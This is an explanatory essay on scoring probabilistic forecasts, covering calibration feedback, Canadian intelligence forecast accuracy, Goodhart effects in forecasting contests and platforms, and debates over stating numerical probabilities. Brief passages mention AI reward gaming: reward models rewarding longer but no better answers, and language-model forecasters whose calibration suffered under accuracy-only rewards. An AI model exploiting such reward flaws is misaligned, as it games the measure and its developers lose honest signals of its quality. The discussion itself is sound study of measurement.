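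The superforecasters' result is harder to interpret, because all of the top performers went into elite teams. Mellers and colleagues point out that if luck had put them at the top, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. They did not, which is strong evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how much they gained from working together. They may have done nearly as well in ordinary teams. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. To separate talent from the effect of the elite teams, the project would have had to leave a random half of the top 60 where they were.

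For an organisation that only wants better forecasts, the distinction may not matter much. If its forecasts can be scored, it can use the scores to find its best forecasters and rely on them more, even if nobody's judgement improves.

### What feedback adds

All the volunteers saw their Brier scores, so the tournament had no comparison group without feedback. Moore and colleagues suspect that regular feedback helped to keep people well calibrated, but their data give little support for this. Volunteers with three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues report in their results that calibration improved within each year, but write in their discussion that it did not.

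Laboratory experiments suggest that the kind of feedback matters. Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Telling them only the outcomes had very little effect. Showing them how their stated probabilities compared with actual frequencies improved their calibration, in a single step between the second and third sessions. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, also found that feedback on performance reduced overconfidence. In an experiment on share prices, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that even telling forecasters only the outcomes improved their calibration, but they became more skilful only with fuller feedback.

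Calibration feedback probably works better than outcomes alone because it shows forecasters many of their forecasts together. Friedman's two-minute training of NATO officials applied the same principle to other people's forecasts. Feedback on a small number of cases may achieve nothing, or make people wrongly doubt themselves. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which 69 junior doctors diagnosed 12 cases and rated their confidence. Feedback had no detectable effect on their overall calibration, but the doctors who received it were less confident than the others, relative to their accuracy, about the cases they had got right.

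### Scoring 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts

According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most intelligence agencies do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know what biases their analysts have. Without those records, they could not draw up a calibration table. One exception was the Canadian intelligence division covering the Middle East and Africa. Its director, Alan Barnes, had analysts write a number such as "1/10" after each approved phrase. The psychologist David Mandel explains in Policy Options that clients never saw these numbers, which Barnes used to remind analysts what the words meant. Barnes was already tracking outcomes when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

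Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made between 2005 and 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged what had happened. The average Brier score was

0.240 (base-rate variance) + 0.016 (miscalibration) − 0.182 (discrimination) = 0.074

The analysts' discrimination was 76% of the maximum, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The best experts in Tetlock's earlier study of political forecasting reached only about 20% of the maximum. The comparison is unfair because Tetlock's experts answered questions he had set, while the analysts wrote their own forecasts and had managers and colleagues check them.

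The analysts were underconfident. On average, their probabilities were about eight points too close to 50%, and the gap was wider for forecasts that were difficult or important to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think analysts become cautious because they have to defend their judgements to sceptical readers. They didn't test this explanation, but the pattern counts against the idea that the forecasts were simply too easy.

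Without scores, the division would probably have tried to correct overconfidence, although its analysts were underconfident. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* criticizes analyst training for warning about overconfidence and virtually ignoring underconfidence. Such a warning would have helped most of the NATO officials in Friedman's survey, but it would have made the division's forecasts worse.

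Because the forecasts were numerical, Mandel and Barnes could also calculate a correction. They moved each forecast away from 50%, so that 6 in 10 became 7.5 in 10 and 7.5 in 10 became 9 in 10. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from about 13 percentage points to about 5. They warn against copying the correction elsewhere, and they tested it on the same forecasts they had used to design it, so it would probably do less well on new ones. It also turned 9 in 10 into certainty. If one of those forecasts proved wrong, the penalty would be finite under the Brier score but infinite under the log score.

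About 20% of the forecasts that had a number were still worded too loosely for the experts to say clearly whether the event had happened. Another 372 forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" instead of a number. When Mandel and Barnes treated these as 50%, the average Brier score rose to 0.097.

The division's fixed phrases would have been almost as easy to score as its numbers. Researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, developed a way to score looser language and applied it to ten published intelligence products. Events that the writers described in stronger terms happened more often. But anyone using a method like this has to assume what the writers meant, so it can't reliably detect an eight-point bias.

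### What a score leaves out

The Brier score covers only 39% of the 3,881 judgements in the Canadian reports. A quarter were explanations, such as the probable cause of a past event, and another 15% were conditional forecasts about what would follow if something else happened. Policymakers may need explanations and conditional forecasts as much as they need predictions. An analyst may correctly say that a government has a 70% chance of falling but, without understanding why it is unstable, have no idea what might help.

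Readers need to see a forecaster's reasons as well as her score, because she can reason badly and still be well calibrated if her errors cancel out. Judging the arguments alone isn't enough, since Tetlock reports that the ability to tell a good explanatory story is only weakly related to accuracy. Having both is especially important when circumstances change, because a method that used to work may stop working.

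The score also doesn't measure how difficult or useful the questions are. The Canadian forecasts had a base-rate variance of 0.240, close to the maximum of 0.25, because nearly half of the events happened. This doesn't show that the questions were hard. A list of 50 certainties and 50 impossibilities would have a variance of 0.25, and anyone could get a perfect score of 0 on it. The score also gives no credit for thinking of a good question. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Friedman asked whether Saddam Hussein had made Iraq what it was or Iraq had made him. Friedman did not know the answer, but Tetlock calls the question brilliant and thinks the US government should have given it much more thought.

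An ordinary average score gives every event the same weight. An analyst who puts the chance of a war at 5% adds only 0.009 to her average over 100 questions if the war breaks out, the same as if she had been equally wrong about a minor election. An organisation can give important questions more weight, and forecasters still do best by being honest as long as it sets the weights in advance. MacKay describes another solution for rare disasters such as earthquakes. The forecaster receives 1 − q for stating a probability of q, and loses the natural logarithm of 1/q if the earthquake comes. Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten costs her a tenth of her normal pay, but if there is an earthquake, it reduces her loss from 13.8 times her normal pay to 2.3 times. She still does best by stating what she believes, but a missed earthquake costs her far more than a false alarm.

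## How rewarding forecast scores distorts forecasts

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score can remain a good measure of forecasts when it becomes a target, but only if forecasters care about nothing except their expected score. Few rewards encourage this. Websites, employers and contest organisers usually reward something calculated from the scores, such as a rank, a title or a share of a prize, and they often let forecasters choose which questions to answer. Both practices let forecasters gain without improving their judgement.

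Some of the damage occurs without any dishonesty. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of four kinds of Goodhart effect. In adversarial Goodhart, people game the measure. Regressional Goodhart arises whenever a measure is an imperfect guide to the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that drafts players on height alone will get some good players, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best. Extremal Goodhart occurs when people push a measure outside the range in which it tracked the goal. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of rewarding long answers. If longer answers tend to be better only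 because they contain more information, rewarding length will produce longer answers that are no better.

### Faking good calibration

Suppose a forecaster has given ten events a 70% chance, and only five happened. She then gives a 70% chance to seven more events that she is certain will happen, such as the sun rising on each of the next seven days. Once they happen, 12 of her 17 forecasts, or 71%, have come true, and she looks almost perfectly calibrated.

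The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so it penalizes her for mislabeling the sunrises, but it still rewards her for adding them. She scores 0.09 on each sunrise when she could have scored 0 by saying 100%, so her average is 0.208 instead of 0.171. Both averages are much better than the 0.290 she scored on the original ten forecasts, because easy questions lower the average whichever way she labels them.

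The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that over a short run, even a well-informed forecaster has a reason to misreport if people judge her only on calibration. The frequency of a broad class of events is more predictable than the frequency of a narrow one, so she can expect a closer match by ignoring some of what she knows. Take Ben, the rain forecaster who gives 40 days a 60% chance and 60 days a 10% chance, and suppose that these are the true probabilities and that the days are independent. Luck will still move the actual frequencies a little away from his forecasts. Over 100 days

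expected miscalibration if he is honest = (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.0033

expected miscalibration if he says 30% every day = (40 × 0.24 + 60 × 0.09) / 100² = 0.0015

If Ben ignored everything he knows about individual days, he would more than halve his expected miscalibration, but his expected Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.21.

A longer record does not solve the problem. Seidenfeld pointed out that any forecaster whose probabilities are consistent, and who learns the outcomes as she goes, expects to be calibrated in the long run. Good calibration is therefore no reason to prefer one such forecaster's opinions to another's. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) describes a 1998 result by Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who proved that some forecasting procedures are guaranteed to become calibrated in the long run, no matter what happens. Someone who knows nothing about the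 subject could follow such a procedure.

Foster and Hart argue that a forecaster's expertise lies in how she sorts events into groups, which discrimination measures. They also show that an outsider can repair her calibration without losing that expertise, by replacing each probability she states with the share of events given that probability that have happened so far. An employer choosing between a well-calibrated forecaster and one who discriminates well should usually choose the second and correct her numbers.

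### Forecasting to win

Suppose eleven people forecast a single event, and only the one with the best score wins a prize. All of them believe the event has a 60% chance, and ten of them say so. If the eleventh also says 60%, everyone ties, the organisers draw lots, and she has a one in eleven chance of winning. If she says 100%, she wins outright if the event happens, which gives her a 60% chance. Her expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.40, but the prize doesn't depend on it.

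She could forecast 61% and beat ten rivals at 60% just as often as she would with 100%, and her expected score would be only 0.0001 worse than if she said 60%. But her rivals can work this out too, and each of them then has to forecast a higher number than the others. If all ten end up at 100%, her best move is to say 0%, because she then wins alone the 40% of the time that the event doesn't happen. Readers would see ten forecasts of 100% and one of 0%, although all eleven people believed 60%.

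Sempere and Lawsen (2021), both experienced forecasters, examined incentives of this kind on several forecasting websites in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. In one of their simulations, 35 contestants answered ten yes/no questions. Ten contestants were skilled and honest; ten were just as skilled but pushed all their forecasts somewhat towards 0% or 100%; five were skilled but randomly answered 0% or 100% on the question they thought closest to 50%; and ten were unskilled. Over 10,000 runs, the five who gambled on one question did best at reaching the top five. The skilled and honest contestants did worst, behind even the unskilled ones, whose wild forecasts were sometimes lucky.

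The incentive to distort forecasts shrinks as the number of questions grows. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a contest about quantities, in which a contestant who knew the true odds faced 30 others. With five questions, she finished in the top three 13.5% of the time if she was honest and 17.3% of the time if she distorted two of her forecasts in the most profitable way they found. With about ten questions, she had much less to gain from distorting any one forecast.

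The title of superforecaster can have the same effect as a cash prize. When Sempere and Lawsen wrote their paper, users of Good Judgment Open, the public website of Tetlock's company Good Judgment, could earn the title if they had made more than 100 forecasts and were in the top 2%. Someone just outside the top 2% has a lot to gain and little to lose from gambling on a forecast.

In *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, Gregory Lewis, who forecasts on Good Judgment Open, reports that the top performers there on a single question are typically overconfident people who said 0% or 100% on the day it opened and got lucky. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Over most of the range, a better score indicates better judgement, but the very best score on one question more often indicates recklessness. Rankings over small sets of questions are only somewhat more reliable. Lewis's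 own rank across such sets varied from the top 0.1% to well below average.

### Why the best forecaster often loses

Even if every contestant is honest, the winner of a large tournament may not be one of its best forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, up or down at random. This error ranged from almost nothing for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

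Scores worked well for comparing two contestants. One who was off by 10 points beat one who was off by 15 about three times in four. But the winner of the whole tournament most likely ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

The best contestants made almost identical forecasts and got almost identical scores, so together they had little more chance of winning than one person. Contestants around 100th place were off by about 10 points on every question, in different directions. Their scores were worse on average but more varied, and there were enough of them that someone's errors happened to shift their forecasts towards the outcomes.

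Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions that all have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25. People who say 30% or 70% at random score 0.29 on average, but in a field of 300 he expects the winning score to be about 0.23.

Picking the forecaster with the top score is an example of regressional Goodhart, because it selects for luck as well as skill. The usual correction is to assume the winner's skill is closer to average than her score suggests, and to discount her score more when the contest was short or had many entrants.

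The most striking version of the result holds only if some contestants are extremely accurate. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, better forecasters again became more likely to win, though less so than most people would guess. His contestants also made independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. He considers this the model's more serious weakness.

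Aldous thinks his result is a reason to look more closely at how the Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters. The superforecasters kept their lead on the next year's questions, which is a good defence of the project. A contest that awards its prize after one round doesn't check whether the winners keep their lead.

### The flaw in Good Judgment Open's score

A website can also make its score improper by accident. Good Judgment Open averaged each question's daily Brier scores over the time the question was open. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this rule can reward large misstatements, because how long a question stays open may depend on the outcome.

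Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister will resign in two weeks' time, and if she doesn't, she will certainly stay for the rest of the year. A question asks whether she will resign within the year. The forecaster says p for the first two weeks and, if the minister survives them, 0% from then on. If the minister resigns, the question closes, and those two weeks are the whole of it. The forecaster's score is (1 − p)². If the minister stays, the same two weeks are only 2 out of 52, and the score is (2/52)p². So

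expected score = 0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

which is lowest when

p = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 74%

The forecaster improves her expected score from 0.081 to 0.026 by saying 74% when she believes 10%. The distortion arises on questions that can close early only if the event happens, such as whether a leader will leave office or two companies will announce a deal. It gets worse as the early period becomes a smaller part of the question's full length. Sempere and Lawsen put the best-scoring forecast at 99.86% for an event that has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and no chance afterwards. That figure seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives about 88%, but 88% is still far too high for an event with a 1% chance.

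They found that forecasts of whether Thailand's prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, would leave office by April 2021 followed a pattern consistent with the flaw. They think the crowd's probability started out too high. They don't think users were exaggerating on purpose. People whose habits happen to suit a faulty score rise in the rankings, and others treat the score as feedback and learn the wrong lesson. But one question is weak evidence, since a crowd can overestimate the chance of a resignation for many other reasons.

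When Sempere and Lawsen contacted Good Judgment, the company said it already knew about the problem. It said it had reported the problem to the government agency that ran the 2011–2015 tournament, but other participants had voted against a correction. It also said that its professional superforecasters used a platform with a proper scoring rule.

The flaw therefore casts doubt on some of the tournament's findings, including the value of extremizing, which means pushing a crowd's combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening halfway through a question and no chance afterwards. Raising the first-half forecast from 60% to 75% improves the expected score under the flawed rule, from 0.168 to 0.150, but worsens the ordinary Brier score from 0.240 to 0.263. Sempere and Lawsen guess that the overall effect on the research was small. They also note that the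 Good Judgment Project beat its rivals by 35% to 72%, far more than the 10% to 20% they think it could have gained by exploiting the rule.

Ben Roesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds the software for Good Judgment Open, replied that extremizing had also improved the crowd's Brier score on his company's platforms. If the company measured the improvement with the same daily average, its evidence has the same weakness.

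It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has since corrected its public score. CSET-Foretell, another website that used the same software and scoring, has closed. It began at Georgetown University and ended as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its archived leaderboards still rank people by relative Brier score, the difference between a forecaster's score and the crowd's.

Metaculus avoids the flaw by fixing the weight of each day in advance. If a question closes early, every remaining day counts as a zero, which on its scale means neither good nor bad. In the example of the minister, the two weeks would count for 2/52 of the score whether she resigned or not, and the best forecast would be 10%. But someone who correctly predicts an early event gets a disappointingly small score. This confused enough users that the site added an explanation to its guide.

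### Easy questions, copied forecasts and kept secrets

A forecaster who can choose her questions can improve her average without forecasting any better. Suppose her average Brier score is 0.16. If she knows that an event has a 30% chance and says so, she should expect to score 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which would make her average worse. Sempere and Lawsen show that she should skip every question whose true probability lies between 20% and 80%. Any forecast between 40% and 60% is certain to worsen her average, because she will score more than 0.4² = 0.16 whichever way the question resolves. Questions in this range are often the ones on which a decision-maker most needs help.

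Relative scores partly solve this, since a hard question is hard for the crowd too. But if the crowd says 5% and she knows the event is impossible, she can gain only 0.05² = 0.0025 by saying 0%. Good forecasters beat the crowd by at least ten times as much on a typical question, so answering would lower her average lead. Lewis adds that the crowd is easier to beat on political questions, which attract weaker forecasters, than on technical ones. The leads of two people who answered different questions are therefore hard to compare.

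A website can remove the incentive to skip questions by adding up the relative scores instead of averaging them. But forecasters may then be able to raise their scores by copying. For example, if two people say 40% and 80%, a third who knows nothing about the subject could enter their average, 60%.

| Outcome | Scores of the first two | Their average score | Copier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.36 and 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
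| Event does not happen | 0.16 and 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The copier beats the average score by 0.04 whatever happens. Roesch says copying gains nothing on his company's platforms, because a forecaster gets the same result by not answering. That is correct if the platform compares people with the crowd's combined forecast, but not if it compares them with the average of everyone's scores, as in the table.

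Metaculus used a points system until late 2023. Lawsen, then one of the site's top 50 forecasters, thought that someone could reach the top 100 under that system within a few months just by copying the crowd's forecasts. Copying also makes the crowd's forecast slower to react to news, because copiers seldom update their forecasts. Metaculus now hides the crowd's forecast at the start of many tournament questions.

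A forecaster willing to cheat outright could create puppet accounts and have them make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered, to look better by comparison. This is a clear case of adversarial Goodhart, though Sempere and Lawsen describe it only as a possibility.

More commonly, forecasters withhold information. Posting a useful fact helps a forecaster's rivals catch up. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that he commented less after realising this, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. Nine of the top ten had commented on between 0.7% and 21% of the questions they forecast, and the other on 60%. These figures don't show that competition caused forecasters to comment so little, because writing comments also takes time, and there was no comparison group of people with nothing to win. Roesch accepts that forecasters have a reason to withhold information,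 but doubts that they can mislead each other for long, because everyone can see the probabilities they enter.

Organisers can get forecasters to write more by asking them to. Users of the RAND platform were asked to give a written reason with every forecast, and they wrote 183,752 reasons for 200,901 forecasts. The total does not show how often users left out their best evidence.

Rewards for activity can fail in a different way. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), the RAND Forecasting Initiative urged people to update often because the most accurate forecasters did so, and it sometimes paid people for forecasting several times within a set period. But frequent updating may only be a sign that someone follows the news closely. If so, paying for updates risks causal Goodhart, since people could update more often without learning anything new.

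### Wrong answers and false polls

Similar problems arise when researchers train language models to forecast or rank them by their forecasts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) advises against using accuracy as the main measure on yes/no questions. If an event happens, a model gets the same credit for a forecast of 51% as for one of 99%. Developers who rewarded a model for accuracy alone found that its calibration suffered, and they combined accuracy with a version of the Brier score instead. Even a proper rule stops being proper when some of the recorded outcomes are wrong. If a system records the wrong outcome for 5% of questions, a model gets the best expected score by forecasting 95% for an event that is certain to happen. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, because each misses different faults.

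People with money at stake can also corrupt the information that other forecasters use. In July 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a survey in which the musician Kid Rock led Senator Debbie Stabenow of Michigan by 30% to 26%. On PredictIt, a political betting website, a share that would pay $1 if Stabenow won re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents, then ended the day at 70. Sempere and Lawsen quote an investigation by the news site FiveThirtyEight, which treated the survey as a fake. Anyone who knew it was false could have profited by betting against Kid Rock after the price moved. The pollster denied that this was the purpose, and the political scientist Michael McDonald thought the main motive was probably to fool the press.

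The false poll could move the market's price but not the outcome of the bet, which depended on the election. If one website's figures or a vote among the market's own users decides the outcome instead, bettors also have a reason to interfere with the figures or the vote.

### What people reward when there is no score

These problems don't justify going back to unscored opinions. Editors and employers also reward experts who never give a number, by quoting and promoting them, and must judge those experts somehow. Lewis says the usual substitutes for scores are subject expertise, social status and an impressive writing style, and calls them inaccurate. He offers no data, but Tetlock's finding that good storytelling is only weakly related to accuracy supports him.

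Goodhart's law applies more strongly to these substitutes than to a Brier score. A commentator can learn to sound more fluent and confident without being right more often, and honesty gives her no advantage because nobody counts her misses. A forecaster who exaggerates to win a short contest worsens her expected Brier score, and this will show if people keep a long record.

Lewis still has serious doubts about ranking people by their scores. If people's reputations depended heavily on their rank on a forecasting website, fear of losing it might stop them from attempting hard questions. Those near the bottom might give up, even though they would have improved with practice and their forecasts still add something to the crowd's forecast.

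Websites reduce these risks by also rewarding activity, but this makes a forecaster's rank harder to interpret. Lewis imagines two forecasters, Alice and Bob. Alice starts badly but becomes a good and regular forecaster. Bob is brilliant but leaves as soon as he has a record to boast about. Alice has probably done more for the website, but someone who needs one accurate forecast should ask Bob. Lewis concludes that people should treat scores as useful indicators, not targets.

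### Remedies and their costs

Most of the remedies in the table come from Sempere and Lawsen. Each one deals with a particular distortion and has its own cost.

| Remedy | Distortion it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the winner by lottery, with better odds for better scores | Gambling for first place | Little reward for skill |
| Award prizes over many more questions | Gambling and lucky winners | Time and money to write and settle the questions |
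| Enter the crowd's forecast wherever someone gives no answer | Skipping hard questions | No credit for being the first to forecast |
| Pay a group for its joint score | Withholding information | Members can rely on each other's work |
| Keep the winners anonymous | Gambling for prestige | Organisers may have to offer more money |
| Fix the weight of each day in advance | Inflated early forecasts | Confusingly small scores for correct forecasts |

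The contest with eleven forecasters shows both the merit and the cost of a lottery. Suppose the organisers give each person this chance of winning:

chance = (1 + average Brier score of the other ten − own Brier score) / 11

The eleven chances always add up to 1. In this formula, a contestant's forecast affects only her own score, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If everyone says 60%, each has a 9.1% chance of winning. If she says 100% instead, her expected chance falls to 7.6%. Even a contestant who knew the outcome in advance would win only 11.3% of the time. A steeper formula would reward skill more, but it would again give contestants a reason to gamble. Cultivate Labs has used lotteries of this general kind, and Roesch found them "somewhat helpful".

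As a compromise, Metaculus has since March 2024 divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, which measures how far her log scores were ahead of other people's. Squaring rewards effort, but it also makes risk attractive. A certain total of 10 has a square of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 has an average square of 200. With many independent questions, one gamble hardly changes the total, and Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" in that case. This argument is weaker for someone whose total is below zero late in a tournament, because she is not in line for a prize and so has no money to lose by gambling.

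Paying people to cooperate is harder. Sempere and Lawsen propose a rule that pays each forecaster partly for her own accuracy and partly for the crowd's, so that she gains by sharing what she knows. This incentive holds only if the organisers pay each forecaster the amount of her score, rather than using scores to divide a fixed prize. They therefore can't know the total cost in advance, which makes the rule unattractive to funders.

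Strict rules can also drive people away. Roesch says that getting people to forecast at all has been a much bigger problem for his company than which questions they choose. Requiring everyone to answer every question would make the scores fairer, but if half the users left, the crowd's forecast would probably be less accurate than if they had stayed and chosen their own questions.

An organisation that mainly wants good forecasts doesn't need to hold a contest. The RAND Forecasting Initiative invited people with strong records over time to become "Pros", paid them a monthly stipend and had them work in small teams. Scores still affected who got the money, so forecasters had some reason to chase high scores. But one lucky gamble does little to improve a long record, and people on a stipend lose less by telling their teammates what they know.

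## Whether a number claims more knowledge than the forecaster has

Contests and prizes can lead forecasters to misreport probabilities they might otherwise state honestly. An older objection is that on many questions even a probability stated honestly is misleading, because nobody knows enough to justify one.

Keynes (1937), in the article *The General Theory of Employment*, ranked subjects by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years' time. People still have to act, so they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities, assuming that the future will resemble the present and copying one another. Keynes thought that opinions with so little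 basis could change suddenly and violently. On this view, a percentage that many experts share may be only a convention.

Intelligence officials have made a similar complaint. Mark Lowenthal, who asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, also warned that numbers convey "a degree of precision that does not exist". The US National Intelligence Council wrote in a 2007 estimate that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts had the same worry, but also feared that managers would use the numbers to evaluate them. The fear of evaluation gives analysts, but not their readers, a reason to avoid numbers.

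In the Good Judgment Project's data, good forecasters' fine distinctions carried information, which partly answers Lowenthal's question. The data also suggest that Keynes was too sweeping about wars, at least for forecasts a few months ahead. They do not cover copper prices twenty years ahead, and they do not show whether a listener who hears "70%" will imagine better evidence than the forecaster has.

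### Two kinds of 50%

Suppose someone has to give the probability that a fair coin will land heads, and the probability that candidate A will beat candidate B in a country she knows nothing about. She should say 50% for both, even though she knows almost everything relevant about the coin and almost nothing about the election. If she had to bet immediately, she should pay the same for a ticket on heads as for a ticket on candidate A with the same prize.

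The difference shows when she learns more. Say she is about to read an opinion poll, and thinks it equally likely to move her estimate to 80% or to 20%. The average of the two is 50%, so 50% is still the right figure for now. Her expected Brier score is 0.25 on both questions before she reads the poll. Afterwards it is

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

on the election, and still 0.25 on the coin. The improvement of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 by which she expected to move. This holds in general. If a forecaster revises her estimates correctly, the expected improvement in her Brier score equals the average squared size of the revision. An estimate that new evidence could easily move is therefore one that is worth researching.

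*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates the probability that a judgement is true from government analysts' confidence in it. That confidence depends partly on how good the evidence is and how widely reasonable people disagree.

American officials had trouble separating likelihood from confidence in the spring of 2011, when they debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that estimates ranged from 30% or 40% up to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. The CIA's deputy director put the probability at 60%, according to the public radio station KUER (2014). A week after the raid, Obama called it "a 55-45 situation".

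Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a decision-maker can always condense a spread of estimates into a single figure. If Obama had thought that analysts at 40%, 60% and 95% were equally credible, his own probability should have been their average, 65%. The spread would still have mattered to whether he should wait for better intelligence, but not if he had to decide that night, when only the 65% would have been relevant.

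### Saying how far an estimate might move

The forecaster Gregory Lewis suggests stating the number and then saying separately how far new evidence would move it. He calls this resilience.

Lewis gives the example of a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan within the year. If he says only "12%", listeners may think he has grounds for ruling out 10%. The usual remedy, saying "10%" or "pretty unlikely", discards information without solving the problem, because "10%" could equally be the result of months of work. Lewis would rather say that he puts the chance at 12%, but would expect his estimate to change by six percentage points if he spent another five hours on it. He could also say that he would not be surprised if a group of superforecasters put the chance anywhere between 0% and 45%.

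The six points have to mean movement in either direction. Anyone who expects further work to raise her estimate should raise it now.

Rounding does more damage when the number is used in a calculation. Suppose a relief programme would save 5,000 lives if there were a famine. With a 12% chance of famine, it would save 600 lives on average, but rounding to 10% reduces that figure to 500. Lewis argues that if a charity's decision depends on this difference, the guess is worth improving, though the charity might think it absurd to let its decision depend on the difference between two guesses. If there is no time to improve the guess, Lewis says the charity should use the 12%, which is still slightly more likely to lead to the right decision.

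Forecasters can check their statements of resilience. Someone who predicts that five hours' work will move her estimate by six points can do that work on a sample of questions. If her estimates typically move by fifteen, she was too sure of her first guesses. She may well find this, since people are overconfident about the events themselves. Lewis also accepts that stating resilience is often not worth the extra words, as when someone going into town says she'll be back in about a quarter of an hour.

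### Ranges, and beliefs with no single probability

A range such as "between 5% and 25%" is shorter, and some of Lewis's readers prefer it for that reason. But listeners can't tell what it covers. The forecaster may mean that further research would probably leave her estimate in that range, that experts' estimates fall within it, or merely that she feels unable to choose a number. A range for a quantity is less ambiguous. If she predicts between 10 and 30 millimetres of rain, anyone can measure whether the rainfall was within her range. A famine either happens or doesn't, so the outcome can't be checked against a range of 5% to 25% in the same way.

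With the range, the listener also has to choose the figure she needs for her decision, whereas Lewis's format includes that figure and how firmly he holds it.

Some philosophers think a range can be more than shorthand. On their view, thin evidence may not justify any single probability, and a reasonable person's belief is then spread over a range. For example, someone might have no preference between receiving £10 if a fair coin lands heads and receiving £10 if candidate A wins an election. If she gave both events a 50% chance, she would choose the coin once its prize rose to £11. If she is still undecided, her belief about the election does not seem to be 50%, or any other exact number.

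This kind of belief can make her miss a certain profit. Suppose she will pay at most 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if A wins, and the same for one that pays £1 if A loses. If a seller offers her each ticket for 45p, she turns both down, although together they cost 90p and are certain to pay £1. Defenders of the view can reply that she would buy the pair if she saw both offers at once. But many real decisions arrive one at a time, and a minister who must decide whether to evacuate a town can't act on every probability from 5% to 25%. A range of probabilities may describe what someone honestly believes better than a single number does, but it helps much less with the decision.

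### Do numbers make people readier to take risks?

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the National Intelligence Council's worry in a companion to their experiment on people's own estimates. They wrote three fictional cases: a raid to free hostages held by ISIS, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some participants read the odds in words from a seven-phrase scale, and others as percentages. In the neutral version of the hostage case, analysts thought it "likely", or 65% likely, that the hostages were in the suspected compound. The odds were "very likely" or 80% in the optimistic version, and an "even chance" or 50% in the pessimistic one. Participants then rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

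If numbers create an illusion of rigour, they might make people more willing to act, more responsive to both good and bad odds, or less willing to wait. The table shows how much support for acting changed when people read numbers instead of words.

| Participants | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic | All versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
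| 1,458 people recruited online | −0.39 | −0.75 | −0.16 | −0.45 |
| 199 officials at Air University (neutral hostage case only) | – | −0.81 | – | – |

None of the three predictions came true. Numbers clearly reduced support for acting among the online participants and the Air University officials, but the overall difference among the War College officials could easily have been due to chance. Numbers also made people more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for delay was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words.

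Friedman and colleagues do not know whether this caution came from thinking harder about the risks or from distrust of numerical judgements. A simpler possibility is that the words made the missions sound safer. In the neutral hostage case, the chance of harming civilians was 35% in the numerical version and "unlikely" in the verbal one, but people in an earlier survey that the researchers cite took "unlikely" to mean about 16%. The chance of a successful rescue was 52% in the numerical version (0.65 × 0.80), but about 59% in the verbal one if readers understood "likely" and "very likely" as people in that survey did. Such a difference could hide an illusion of rigour created by the numbers.

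Both versions also stressed that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that percentages with such a warning don't push officials into action, and weaker evidence about percentages on their own.

### When inventing a number may be worse than intuition

Someone can accept probability theory and still object to made-up probabilities. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of catching a ball. A fielder who tried to calculate the probability of each landing spot would do worse than one who relied on the skills her brain already has. His general advice is that "Numbers should come from numbers." Turning a gut feeling into "one in a thousand" doesn't mean that such events will happen one time in a thousand.

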